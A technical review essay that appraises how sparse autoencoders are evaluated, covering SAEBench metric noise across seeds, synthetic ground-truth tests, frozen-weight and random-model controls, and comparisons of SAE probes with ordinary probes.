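To tell two autoencoders apart, the original sparse probing test at k = 1 requires a score gap almost nine times as wide as sae-probes does. For TPP at n = 50, the required gap is nearly as large as the score itself. At n = 10, which Chanin treats as TPP's usual setting, the score is 0.025 and the same formula gives a required gap of about 0.04, so a single run gives almost no evidence of which autoencoder is better.

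The thresholds also depend on the SAE. One of Ghosh and colleagues' small-data SAEs differs from its reference by 0.02 on sparse probing, which counts as noise under the table's threshold. But on a 16k Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured a standard deviation of only 0.004, which puts the threshold at 0.016, and the same gap would just exceed it. Chanin repeated the measurements on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B and found the same broad pattern, but noise on a given metric could double from one SAE to another. Chanin therefore recommends recomputing the threshold when a comparison is close.

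RAVEL's disentanglement score, the mean of its cause and isolation scores, varies less between runs than either component. Cause and isolation each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, while their mean had one of 0.001. The errors in the two must therefore cancel, presumably because the trained mask favors cause in some runs and isolation in others. If only the cause score is reported, two autoencoders must differ by 0.075 to be told apart reliably.

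Using more seeds for each SAE lowers the threshold. With $S$ seeds per SAE, it is $t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$, or about $2.3s$ for three seeds and $1.5s$ for five. Chanin prints $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which do not follow from the formula. Five seeds per SAE would lower the TPP threshold at n = 50 from 0.083 to about 0.03.

Reseeding noise is too small to explain some SAEBench results, such as Matryoshka's reported lead of 30 to 40 percent on SCR. The Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.26 on SCR at n = 20, so that lead would be 0.08 or more, while the threshold for reseeding noise is about 0.03. The SCR result could still be misleading for other reasons.

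A low reseeding error can also make scores look more reliable than they are, because reseeding holds the rest of the procedure fixed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedure behind automated interpretability scores on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four ways of scoring an explanation. They conclude that the scores don't reflect stable properties of the latents, and that pipeline choices account for most of the variance. Readers can still compare two SAEs that go through the same pipeline, but not a score of 0.84 from one paper with a score of 0.82 from another.

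### Scores during training

To see how the metrics behave as SAEs improve, Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 50 and another of each at 100. Each was trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as SAEBench's own SAEs, and Chanin scored 28 snapshots of each during training.

Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score all improved with training. SCR and TPP with 500 removed latents got worse, with TPP falling by roughly 0.03 to 0.06 per billion tokens, depending on the SAE. TPP improved for all four SAEs when ten or fewer latents were removed and declined for all four at 50 or more, so whether training appears to help depends on the number removed.

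SCR's problem also appears at commonly used settings. At n = 10, the scores of both BatchTopK SAEs fell during training. At n = 20, SAEBench's preferred setting, they fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens, while the score of the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 rose by 0.008. Matryoshka's lead on SCR would therefore grow with longer training even if the Matryoshka SAE hardly improved. Each SAE was trained only once, so the exact slopes deserve little weight.

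Chanin takes the declines as a clear sign of bad metrics, since they imply that an SAE is better before training than after. However, training optimises reconstruction and sparsity, and the pressure for sparsity produces absorption, so an SAE could in principle get worse at isolating concepts while its loss falls. RAVEL and sae-probes scores improved over the same runs, which makes this less likely, but tests on real activations can't settle the question.

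To measure how well each metric separates these four clearly different SAEs, Chanin divides the spread between their average scores by the variation from one snapshot to the next, after removing the overall trend. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the variation between snapshots. The ratio was 14 for squared reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, about 4 for the original sparse probing at k = 1, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement, 1.8 for automated interpretability and below 2 for TPP at n = 10.

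### Close variants and the luck of the seed

Most research on SAE design compares variants that are much more alike than these. Chanin imitated this with four Matryoshka SAEs that differ only in how many inner dictionary sizes the training procedure samples at each step, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant three times with different seeds, using 300 million tokens per run.

With repeated runs, Chanin could split the variance of each score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training seeds of one variant, and movement between snapshots of one run. The share that matters for a ranking is

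$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

In simulations of pure noise with the same design, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, it exceeded 0.20 for only seven of the 34 scores. These are sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, RAVEL disentanglement, and four basic measurements: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the fraction of latents that ever fire. Explained variance is squared error on another scale, and cosine similarity is close to both, so the seven scores provide fewer than seven independent signals.

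For the original sparse probing at k = 1, the variant accounted for 5 percent of the variance and the training seed for 71 percent. The noise from the training seed adds to the reseeding noise in the table above. A gap of 0.04 may be reliable for two particular SAEs but disappear when someone retrains both.

On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at n = 10, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. If winners were random, this would happen on about 13 scores, or 38 percent. The number of scores on which all three seeds produced the same winner is more informative. There were nine, compared with about two expected by chance, and most were basic measurements of reconstruction.

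How this result reflects on the metrics depends on whether the four variants differ in quality. They differ in reconstruction, since their order on squared error is the same for all three seeds. But their latents might be equally good, in which case a metric should find no consistent winner. Either way, if a researcher trains each variant once and reports the best score, that score will often be due to the random seed. The average rank correlation between metrics is therefore more encouraging on the four very different SAEs (0.44) than on the Matryoshka variants (0.08), although each figure is based on only four SAEs.

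### Checking scores against known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe how they built SynthSAEBench-16k, the source of artificial activations mentioned earlier. Its 16,384 feature directions share 768 dimensions, so they have to overlap. Each activation is a sum

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $c_i$ is its strength (zero for most features) and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features fire at a time, some far more often than others. Two-thirds of them sit in trees that imitate relations such as animal, dog and golden retriever: a feature can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together.

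The SAEs receive the activations but not the directions. They have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs also have fewer latents than a language model has features. The SAEs are then graded on two measures.

GT-MCC (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient) concerns the decoder. An algorithm pairs each latent's direction $w_j$ with a different true direction so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

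$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

GT-F1 measures the encoder by treating each latent as a detector for its matching feature. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). Letting more latents fire tends to raise GT-MCC or leave it unchanged, but it produces false positives that lower GT-F1.

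Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five architectures at seven levels of L0, and wrote artificial versions of the SAEBench tasks. The target of a probing task may be whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether either of two features is, since a concept like "the letter L" could combine a capital L feature and a lower-case one. Chanin also built an oracle SAE, whose decoder holds the 4,096 most common true directions and whose encoder returns their exact values. It scores 1.0 on both measures. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so Chanin could not include them.

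The next table gives each metric's rank correlation with the two measures of quality across the 35 trained SAEs. A useful metric should correlate clearly with at least one measure, which is a lenient standard.

| Metric and setting | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
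| Sparse probing, mixed concepts, k = 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP, n = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, n = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, n = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, n = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, n = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does well, but its scores hardly reflect false alarms, because the probe can fit a separate threshold for each latent. The scores also saturate at k = 16, where almost every trained SAE exceeds 0.99 accuracy on single features, while GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

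TPP at n = 10 does not correlate with GT-MCC. The correlation is higher (+0.42) on a control version of the task, built from rare features that the SAEs have too few latents to represent. Removing 500 latents raises the correlation to 0.60 on the real task, but also to 0.71 on the control. This is also the setting at which TPP falls as SAEs train on Gemma.

SCR looks acceptable at n = 10 when only trained SAEs are compared, but 11 of the 35 score higher than the oracle, the SAE with the exact answers. At n = 500, better SAEs tend to score worse. A likely reason is that the code removes a fixed number of latents. The oracle holds the unwanted concept in one or two latents, but the code removes ten, and the others may carry information the classifier needs. A worse SAE spreads the concept over many latents, so removing many does it less harm. If this is right, stopping the removal once the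 concept is gone would make SCR a better test.

The synthetic evidence against TPP is less settled than the evidence against SCR at high n. Chanin repeated the tests on three altered versions of the artificial model, in which features fire more often, less often or with more variable strength. TPP at n = 10 correlated with GT-MCC at 0.65 to 0.77 on these versions, compared with 0.18 on the standard model. Both figures include the oracle and three deliberately damaged SAEs. Among the trained SAEs alone, SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin reads as a sign of fragility. However, each altered model had only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations over five points vary widely by chance. The case for dropping TPP as a measure of quality therefore rests mainly on its reseeding noise and its decline during training.

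### What the known features say about architectures

Artificial data can also test SAEBench's rankings directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 despite poor reconstruction, the same pattern as on Gemma. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstructions improved while their latents got worse. Squared error is the most stable score in the audit, but these results are a reason not to choose SAEs by it, since a stable score can still fail to measure the quality of the latents.

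Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues got a different ranking when they ran SynthSAEBench for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). With 100 active latents, their TopK SAE reached a similarity of 0.83 to the true features, and their Matryoshka SAE only 0.38. They used their own training settings and a slightly different similarity measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned their training settings, adding a term to the Matryoshka loss that revives dead latents. So even when the true features are known, a ranking of architectures can reflect differences in training rather than architecture, as it did with the early ReLU SAEs on absorption.

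The artificial data also make it possible to compare SAEs with a method outside the family. The best SAEs reached a GT-F1 of about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic-regression probes on the same activations, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these reached 0.97. The gap is unsurprising because the probes had labels and the SAEs did not. Every feature in this data is a straight direction, as SAEs assume, so a failure of that assumption cannot explain the gap.

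Real models may break the assumption, which limits what can be concluded about any metric from the synthetic test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate. All the audit's training runs on real activations use one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and its three seeds are the minimum for splitting the variance. Chanin also co-wrote both the suite under audit and the synthetic test. The other SAEBench authors seem not to have published a reply yet, but they had already added sae-probes to the suite after its publication. Sae-probes is probably steadier because it uses more datasets and better-regularised probes, and Chanin suggests extending both changes to the other metrics.

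### Do the scores predict use?

A score could pass all these tests and still not help anyone choose an SAE for a job. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, checked this by comparing each SAE's automated interpretability score with how well its latents steer the language model it was trained on. They trained 90 SAEs with 16k latents on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five architectures (without Matryoshka) and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820.

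Wang and colleagues steered with a latent by adding its direction to the residual stream while the model answered an ordinary instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. For each of 100 latents per SAE, they chose the best of six steering strengths on five instructions and calculated the score on five others.

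Kendall's rank coefficient measures how closely the ranking of SAEs by interpretability matches their ranking by steering performance. It is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Over all 4,005 pairs, the coefficient was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Excluding ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

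The correlation between interpretability and steering depends on sparsity. The coefficient was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 near 50, 0.35 near 80, and slightly negative from 520 upwards. Interpretability is therefore a fair guide to steering for the sparse SAEs that people mostly use, although each of these groups contains only 15 SAEs, drawn from three language models. Within a single model, the coefficient ranged from 0.22 on Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 on Qwen.

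Choosing the right latents mattered more for steering than these correlations might suggest. Wang and colleagues amplified one latent at a time and kept those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale with a maximum of 2. An interpretability score is an average over randomly chosen latents, so it provides little information about the few that steer well.

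The paper's most striking claim is that the link between interpretability and utility vanishes after this selection, with a coefficient of −0.07. The analysis doesn't quite show that, because it correlates interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score afterwards. Suppose selection takes one SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and another from 0.10 to 0.30. The first gains 100% and the second 200%, but the first still steers better. Since the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, using percentage gain is biased against them.

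The 0.298 finding holds despite this objection, but it covers only automated interpretability. Wang and colleagues ran other SAEBench metrics on the same SAEs but did not correlate them with steering. RAVEL would be a natural metric to try, since it already requires the latents to change what the model writes and its scores varied little in the reseeding test.

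## Controls in which the autoencoder or the model has learned little

Most of the scores so far come from fully trained SAEs on fully trained language models. Controls test whether those scores depend on that training by using an SAE or a model that has learned less. If a score hardly changes, a high score is not evidence that an SAE has captured what the control lacks.

These controls can't show that an SAE is useful, because they don't compare it with a rival method. They also have to remove learning from the part that a metric uses, which for some of SAEBench's metrics is only the encoder.

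### Random weights and shuffled directions

Chanin ran the shuffled-decoder and random-weights controls on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents and an L0 of about 125. The scores below are averages over three runs on a reduced set of tasks, so they are comparable with each other but not with Chanin's other results.

| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
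| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, n = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, n = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The SAE with random weights scores below the trained one on all six metrics. Chanin counts all six as clear passes, but the TPP pass is doubtful because the trained SAE's TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs.

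On some metrics, an SAE can score high without any learning. Random weights still give a probing accuracy of 0.744, which Chanin warns could be mistaken for the score of a weak but meaningful SAE. Random latents preserve much of the information in an activation, and among 16,384 of them, a few will happen to respond more to one class of text than to another. The interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge could get by answering "no" every time.

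Shuffling the decoder does not change scores on either probing test or on automated interpretability, because these metrics never use the decoder. An SAE could do very well on them even if every latent wrote the wrong direction into the model. RAVEL, SCR and TPP do use the decoder, and the shuffled SAE scores about the same on them as the random SAE.

### Freezing one part and training the rest

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues keep one part of the SAE at or near its random starting values and train the rest as usual. They use three controls:

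- Frozen Decoder: the latents' directions never change. The encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the code moves any direction that has strayed too far back to the limit. The encoder learns freely.
- Frozen Encoder: the directions that the encoder looks for never change. The SAE learns the thresholds and the decoder.

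The idea for the Soft-Frozen Decoder came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5 percent of training, it explained 80 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 86 percent at the end, but most decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs train "lazily", fitting the data through many small adjustments without discovering new directions, but they show the directions' movement only for the first tenth of training. Karvonen and colleagues also found that most of the improvement in many SAEBench metrics comes in the first 50 million of 500 million training tokens, but they warn that small later gains in score may correspond to large improvements in quality.

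The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Further runs use layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. The dictionaries have 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each control trains on the same 500 million tokens of web text as the ordinary SAE, in the same order and with the same settings.

The main comparison is between the trained SAE and the best control on each metric. The SAE scores 0.90 against the control's 0.87 on automated interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing, 0.72 against 0.73 on RAVEL, and 0.85 against 0.79 on explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls "match" fully trained SAEs, and that current metrics are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

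### Whether the controls really match

The next table gives the full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The interpretability scores are missing because they come from a single run.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
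| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matches the trained autoencoder on every metric. The Frozen Decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on RAVEL. The Soft-Frozen Decoder ties with the trained autoencoder on RAVEL but falls behind on probing. Taking the best control for each metric also favours the controls, because chance tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores.

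The Frozen Decoder isn't entirely random either. Its starting directions imitate the covariance of real activations, which means more of them point where activations vary most. Korznikov and colleagues tried both this method and drawing directions uniformly, and used the better one for each control. With uniform directions, the Frozen Decoder's explained variance falls from 0.570 to 0.430 and its probing accuracy from 0.692 to 0.669.

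They also tested each difference for statistical significance, including both kinds of starting directions where they had tried both, which gave 30 comparisons per metric across two architectures and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent, and in 20 on RAVEL. They say it was not significantly better in roughly a quarter of the probing and RAVEL comparisons, but these counts give 19 of 60, which is nearly a third.

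Most of the ties involve the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The trained SAE was significantly better than this control in only two of six comparisons on probing and none of six on RAVEL. It was significantly better than the other controls in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on RAVEL. An SAE with a truly frozen part therefore usually does worse than the trained SAE, and the evidence that controls match it comes largely from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose encoder and decoder both still learn.

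A tie in these tests is also weak evidence of equality, because each average comes from only three seeds. For example, the trained SAE scores 0.029 higher than the Frozen Decoder on probing. Given the spread between seeds, a 95 percent interval for the true gap runs from about −0.02 to +0.08, so the trained SAE could easily be several points better.

The gap is also below 0.035, the smallest reliable difference between two single runs of this test. Averaging three runs helps, but the trained SAE's scores varied by 0.026 from seed to seed, about three times the reseeding noise behind that threshold. The test may be too noisy to show a difference of this size. With five latents, the noise is lower relative to the differences, and the trained SAE scores 0.052 higher than the best control and 0.126 higher than the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The significance counts exclude the five-latent results.

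### How much a softly frozen decoder can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds like a tight limit, but it allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature of the language model perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training could move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction also has length 1. Its similarity to the starting point is 0.8, so it is within the limit, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.1. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can therefore learn a great deal about the model's features, although each direction keeps a large random component.

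Korznikov and colleagues argue that such alignment is practically impossible. They calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. However, this calculation concerns reaching the feature's exact direction, and a latent can point substantially towards a feature without reaching it.

They also tried stricter limits. A limit of 0.95 allows a direction to turn by only about 18 degrees, so its similarity to a feature perpendicular to its original direction can't exceed about 0.31.

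| Minimum similarity to the start | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

The RAVEL score falls by less than 0.05 while the directions lose about half their possible alignment. This result supports the paper's doubts about RAVEL better than the headline comparison does. RAVEL trains a mask over all the latents, so many latents that each carry a little of the "country" direction can probably together produce a successful edit. If so, a high RAVEL score doesn't require any one latent to represent the country cleanly.

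The RAVEL results from the other two layers are less informative. Trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and nearly all the controls score between 0.48 and 0.52. A mask that transferred nothing would score about 0.5, the mean of never changing the target attribute and always leaving the others alone. One Llama control that collapsed in training, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.500 on probing, still scored 0.485 on RAVEL. The trained SAEs hardly edit anything at these layers, so it isn't surprising that the controls come close. At layer 12, where editing works, the trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all eight comparisons that did not involve the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

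### Controls for the encoder

Chanin's shuffled decoder also changes what can be concluded from the interpretability result. Automated interpretability and sparse probing use only the encoder, which can still learn in both decoder controls, so the controls' high scores can't show that these metrics are insensitive to learning.

The Frozen Encoder is the right control for these two metrics, and it does much worse than the trained SAE on interpretability. Only about 30 percent of its latents score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, while the trained SAE averages 0.90. Interpretability scores therefore depend on a trained encoder.

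The Frozen Encoder also has the lowest probing score of the three, at 0.638, which is close to the 0.65 of a single residual-stream channel. Guessing would give about 0.50 and the trained SAE reaches 0.721, so the Frozen Encoder achieves more than half of the trained SAE's lead over guessing without learning its encoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by chance. This part of their argument is convincing, and Chanin's random SAE supports it.

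The word "match" is thus too strong for most of the results. But the paper's more cautious conclusion, that a good score isn't sufficient evidence of meaningful features, is sound. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend a four-step protocol for anyone who uses standard metrics to claim that a new SAE has learned meaningful features:

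1. Train all three controls alongside the new SAE, with identical data and settings.
2. Run the new SAE and the controls on every metric that supports the claim.
3. Repeat with several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into one verdict.

The last step matters most because the controls behave so differently. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics card, so three controls add about 36 hours per seed. Chanin's two controls need no training, so adding them would take little compute. Shuffling the decoder immediately shows which metrics use it.

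### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

The frozen controls can't show whether the fully trained SAE has found the right features, because nobody knows what those are in Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on artificial activations, simpler than those in SynthSAEBench. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the data. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction is close enough to it; for BatchTopK, the paper's threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.8.

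In the first version, all the features fire equally often. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding three of the 3,200. TopK's success shows that the data contain enough information to find the features, so a lack of information does not explain why the other three designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of latents per activation allows fewer alternative solutions.

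The second version is more realistic, because some features fire far more often than others. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages count every feature equally, which makes the result look worse than it is. The firing rates in this version range from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most frequent 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all firings, and the rarer half account for less than 1 percent. If the 43 percent of features that TopK finds are the most frequent ones, they cover nearly 99 percent of firings. On the same assumption, the other three designs miss close to half of all firings, which is a serious failure but much less extreme than missing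 over 90 percent.

The unweighted figure may be more relevant to anyone looking for rare features, such as those for an unusual kind of deception. With either figure, explained variance does not reveal the problem, because it is about the same for all four designs while their recovery differs by a factor of five or more.

This evidence is not a good reason to choose TopK, because the features in this test fire independently of one another, unlike those in real models. Korznikov and colleagues also applied the frozen controls to TopK SAEs on Gemma, where the controls came about as close as they did for the other designs, and concluded that TopK's advantage comes from the simplified data.

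### Language models that have learned nothing

Another kind of control trains the SAE as usual, but on a language model with random weights. If this SAE scores as well as one trained on a trained model, the score can't depend on anything the model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens for each of five versions of a model:

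- the trained model;
- the model at the start of its training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the trained model fed with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word looks different every time it occurs.

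The noise version scored near chance on automated interpretability. The three versions with random weights scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise version. Their scores overlapped with the trained model's in the largest model, but the gap between them was wider in the smallest models. Random-weight models also gave similar results to trained models on several measures of reconstruction.

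A random network can produce readable latents because it still receives readable text. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of token features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ holds a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

This is the same sparse sum with new directions, so an SAE can still recover it. The word "Tuesday" enters the model as the same vector each time, and a random layer turns it into another fairly consistent vector. An SAE can assign a latent to this vector, and a judge can easily describe that latent. The equation covers only a single matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear layers may make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results on Pythia.

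To check whether the latents really were this simple, they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits with later layers representing more abstract concepts. In the random-weight models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. So the trained and random models produce different latents, but the interpretability score doesn't reflect the difference. But entropy can't replace that score, because the meaningless latents from the noise version also had high entropy.

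Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained models may well capture more than SAEs on random ones, but that an average interpretability score is not enough to show it. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title for the ICLR 2026 conference to one that faults the metrics.

### SAEBench's test on a random model

Karvonen and colleagues responded to the first version in an appendix to the SAEBench paper. They trained two sets of TopK SAEs with 16k latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one on the finished model and one on the model at the start of its training. They used 100 million tokens for each.

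The SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR than those on the random model, which did about as well as individual values from that model's residual stream, or worse. Loss recovered makes no sense for a model that can't predict text, so Karvonen and colleagues instead took the change in predictions caused by zero-ablation and measured how much of it the reconstruction avoids. The trained model's SAEs were clearly better on this too.

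Some of the difference in probing comes from the language models, not the SAEs. A probe on the residual stream reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one, so the random model's SAEs had less information to encode. A model that has learned nothing can add little to the identity of the words, so the 84 percent accuracy suggests that much of what SAEBench's classification tasks require must be available from the words alone.

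On TPP, the random model's SAEs scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a flaw in the metric, because the probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy. The objection is fair, but a probe that starts lower also has less accuracy to lose, which should reduce its TPP score, though it may be easier to disrupt, which would raise the score. The random model's higher score is at least consistent with the other evidence against TPP.

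The two papers seem to disagree most on automated interpretability, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that different scoring methods may partly explain this. Heap and colleagues mainly used "fuzzing", in which the judge sees a passage with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. SAEBench uses a form of "detection", in which the passages are unmarked. Fuzzing points the judge to particular tokens, so the task is especially easy when a latent responds to a single word, and such latents are common in random models. Detection makes the judge consider the whole passage, which could favor latents for broader topics.

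The scoring method is probably not the whole explanation. A judge can also easily detect whether a passage contains "Tuesday", and Heap and colleagues report that detection scores, too, were similar for trained and random models, including Pythia-1B.

The dictionaries also differed in size. Heap and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-1B were 64 times as wide as the model, with about 131,000 latents, whereas SAEBench's had 16,000. The larger dictionaries had enough latents for one per token in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. But Heap and colleagues' results held when they varied the dictionary size on Pythia-160M from about 12,000 to 98,000 latents, which counts against size as the explanation.

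The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Karvonen and colleagues found only a slight advantage for the trained model on automated interpretability, and SAEs from both models scored far above residual-stream channels. They found the large differences on sparse probing and SCR, which Heap and colleagues did not run. Both papers' results are consistent with a random model yielding many latents that are easy to describe but few that correspond to a profession or a topic.

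Results on other models show that interpretability scores can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues' work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models. They suggest that language differs from chess because words are sparse and meaningful. A rare word usually indicates a particular concept, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, and no single symbol in a game's record stands for it.

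## Finding known concepts: autoencoders against ordinary probes

Researchers have compared SAEs with rival methods most thoroughly on classification. These comparisons use labelled texts to test whether an SAE's latents detect a concept better than a probe on the raw activations does.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. They expected SAEs to help most when the training data is poor, for example when labels are few or wrong. If a few latents already represent the concept, a probe that uses only those latents should be less likely to fit irrelevant patterns.

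### The tasks and the competing methods

The task in each dataset is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page or whether the second half of a passage follows logically from the first. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

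Kantamneni and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of SAEBench's main model, and took the last token's activation vector at layer 20. They built their SAE probes like SAEBench's k-sparse probes, but from this token alone, using 16 or 128 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE and a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They used SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and chose the highest available L0 for each width because denser SAEs had given better probes in early runs.

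The rivals get the whole activation vector:

- logistic regression, the ordinary dense probe;
- logistic regression on the vector's principal components;
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of these methods. Plain logistic regression performed best most often, so a user doesn't need an elaborate method to match the strongest baseline.

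They scored every probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### What an SAE adds to a toolset

The main test imitates someone who has several methods available and has to pick one. Kantamneni and colleagues call it the "quiver of arrows":

1. Train the five rival methods on the training data.
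2. Pick the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data.
3. Record that method's AUC on the test data, which played no part in the choice.
4. Add the SAE probes to the toolset and repeat the choice.
5. Subtract the first test score from the second.

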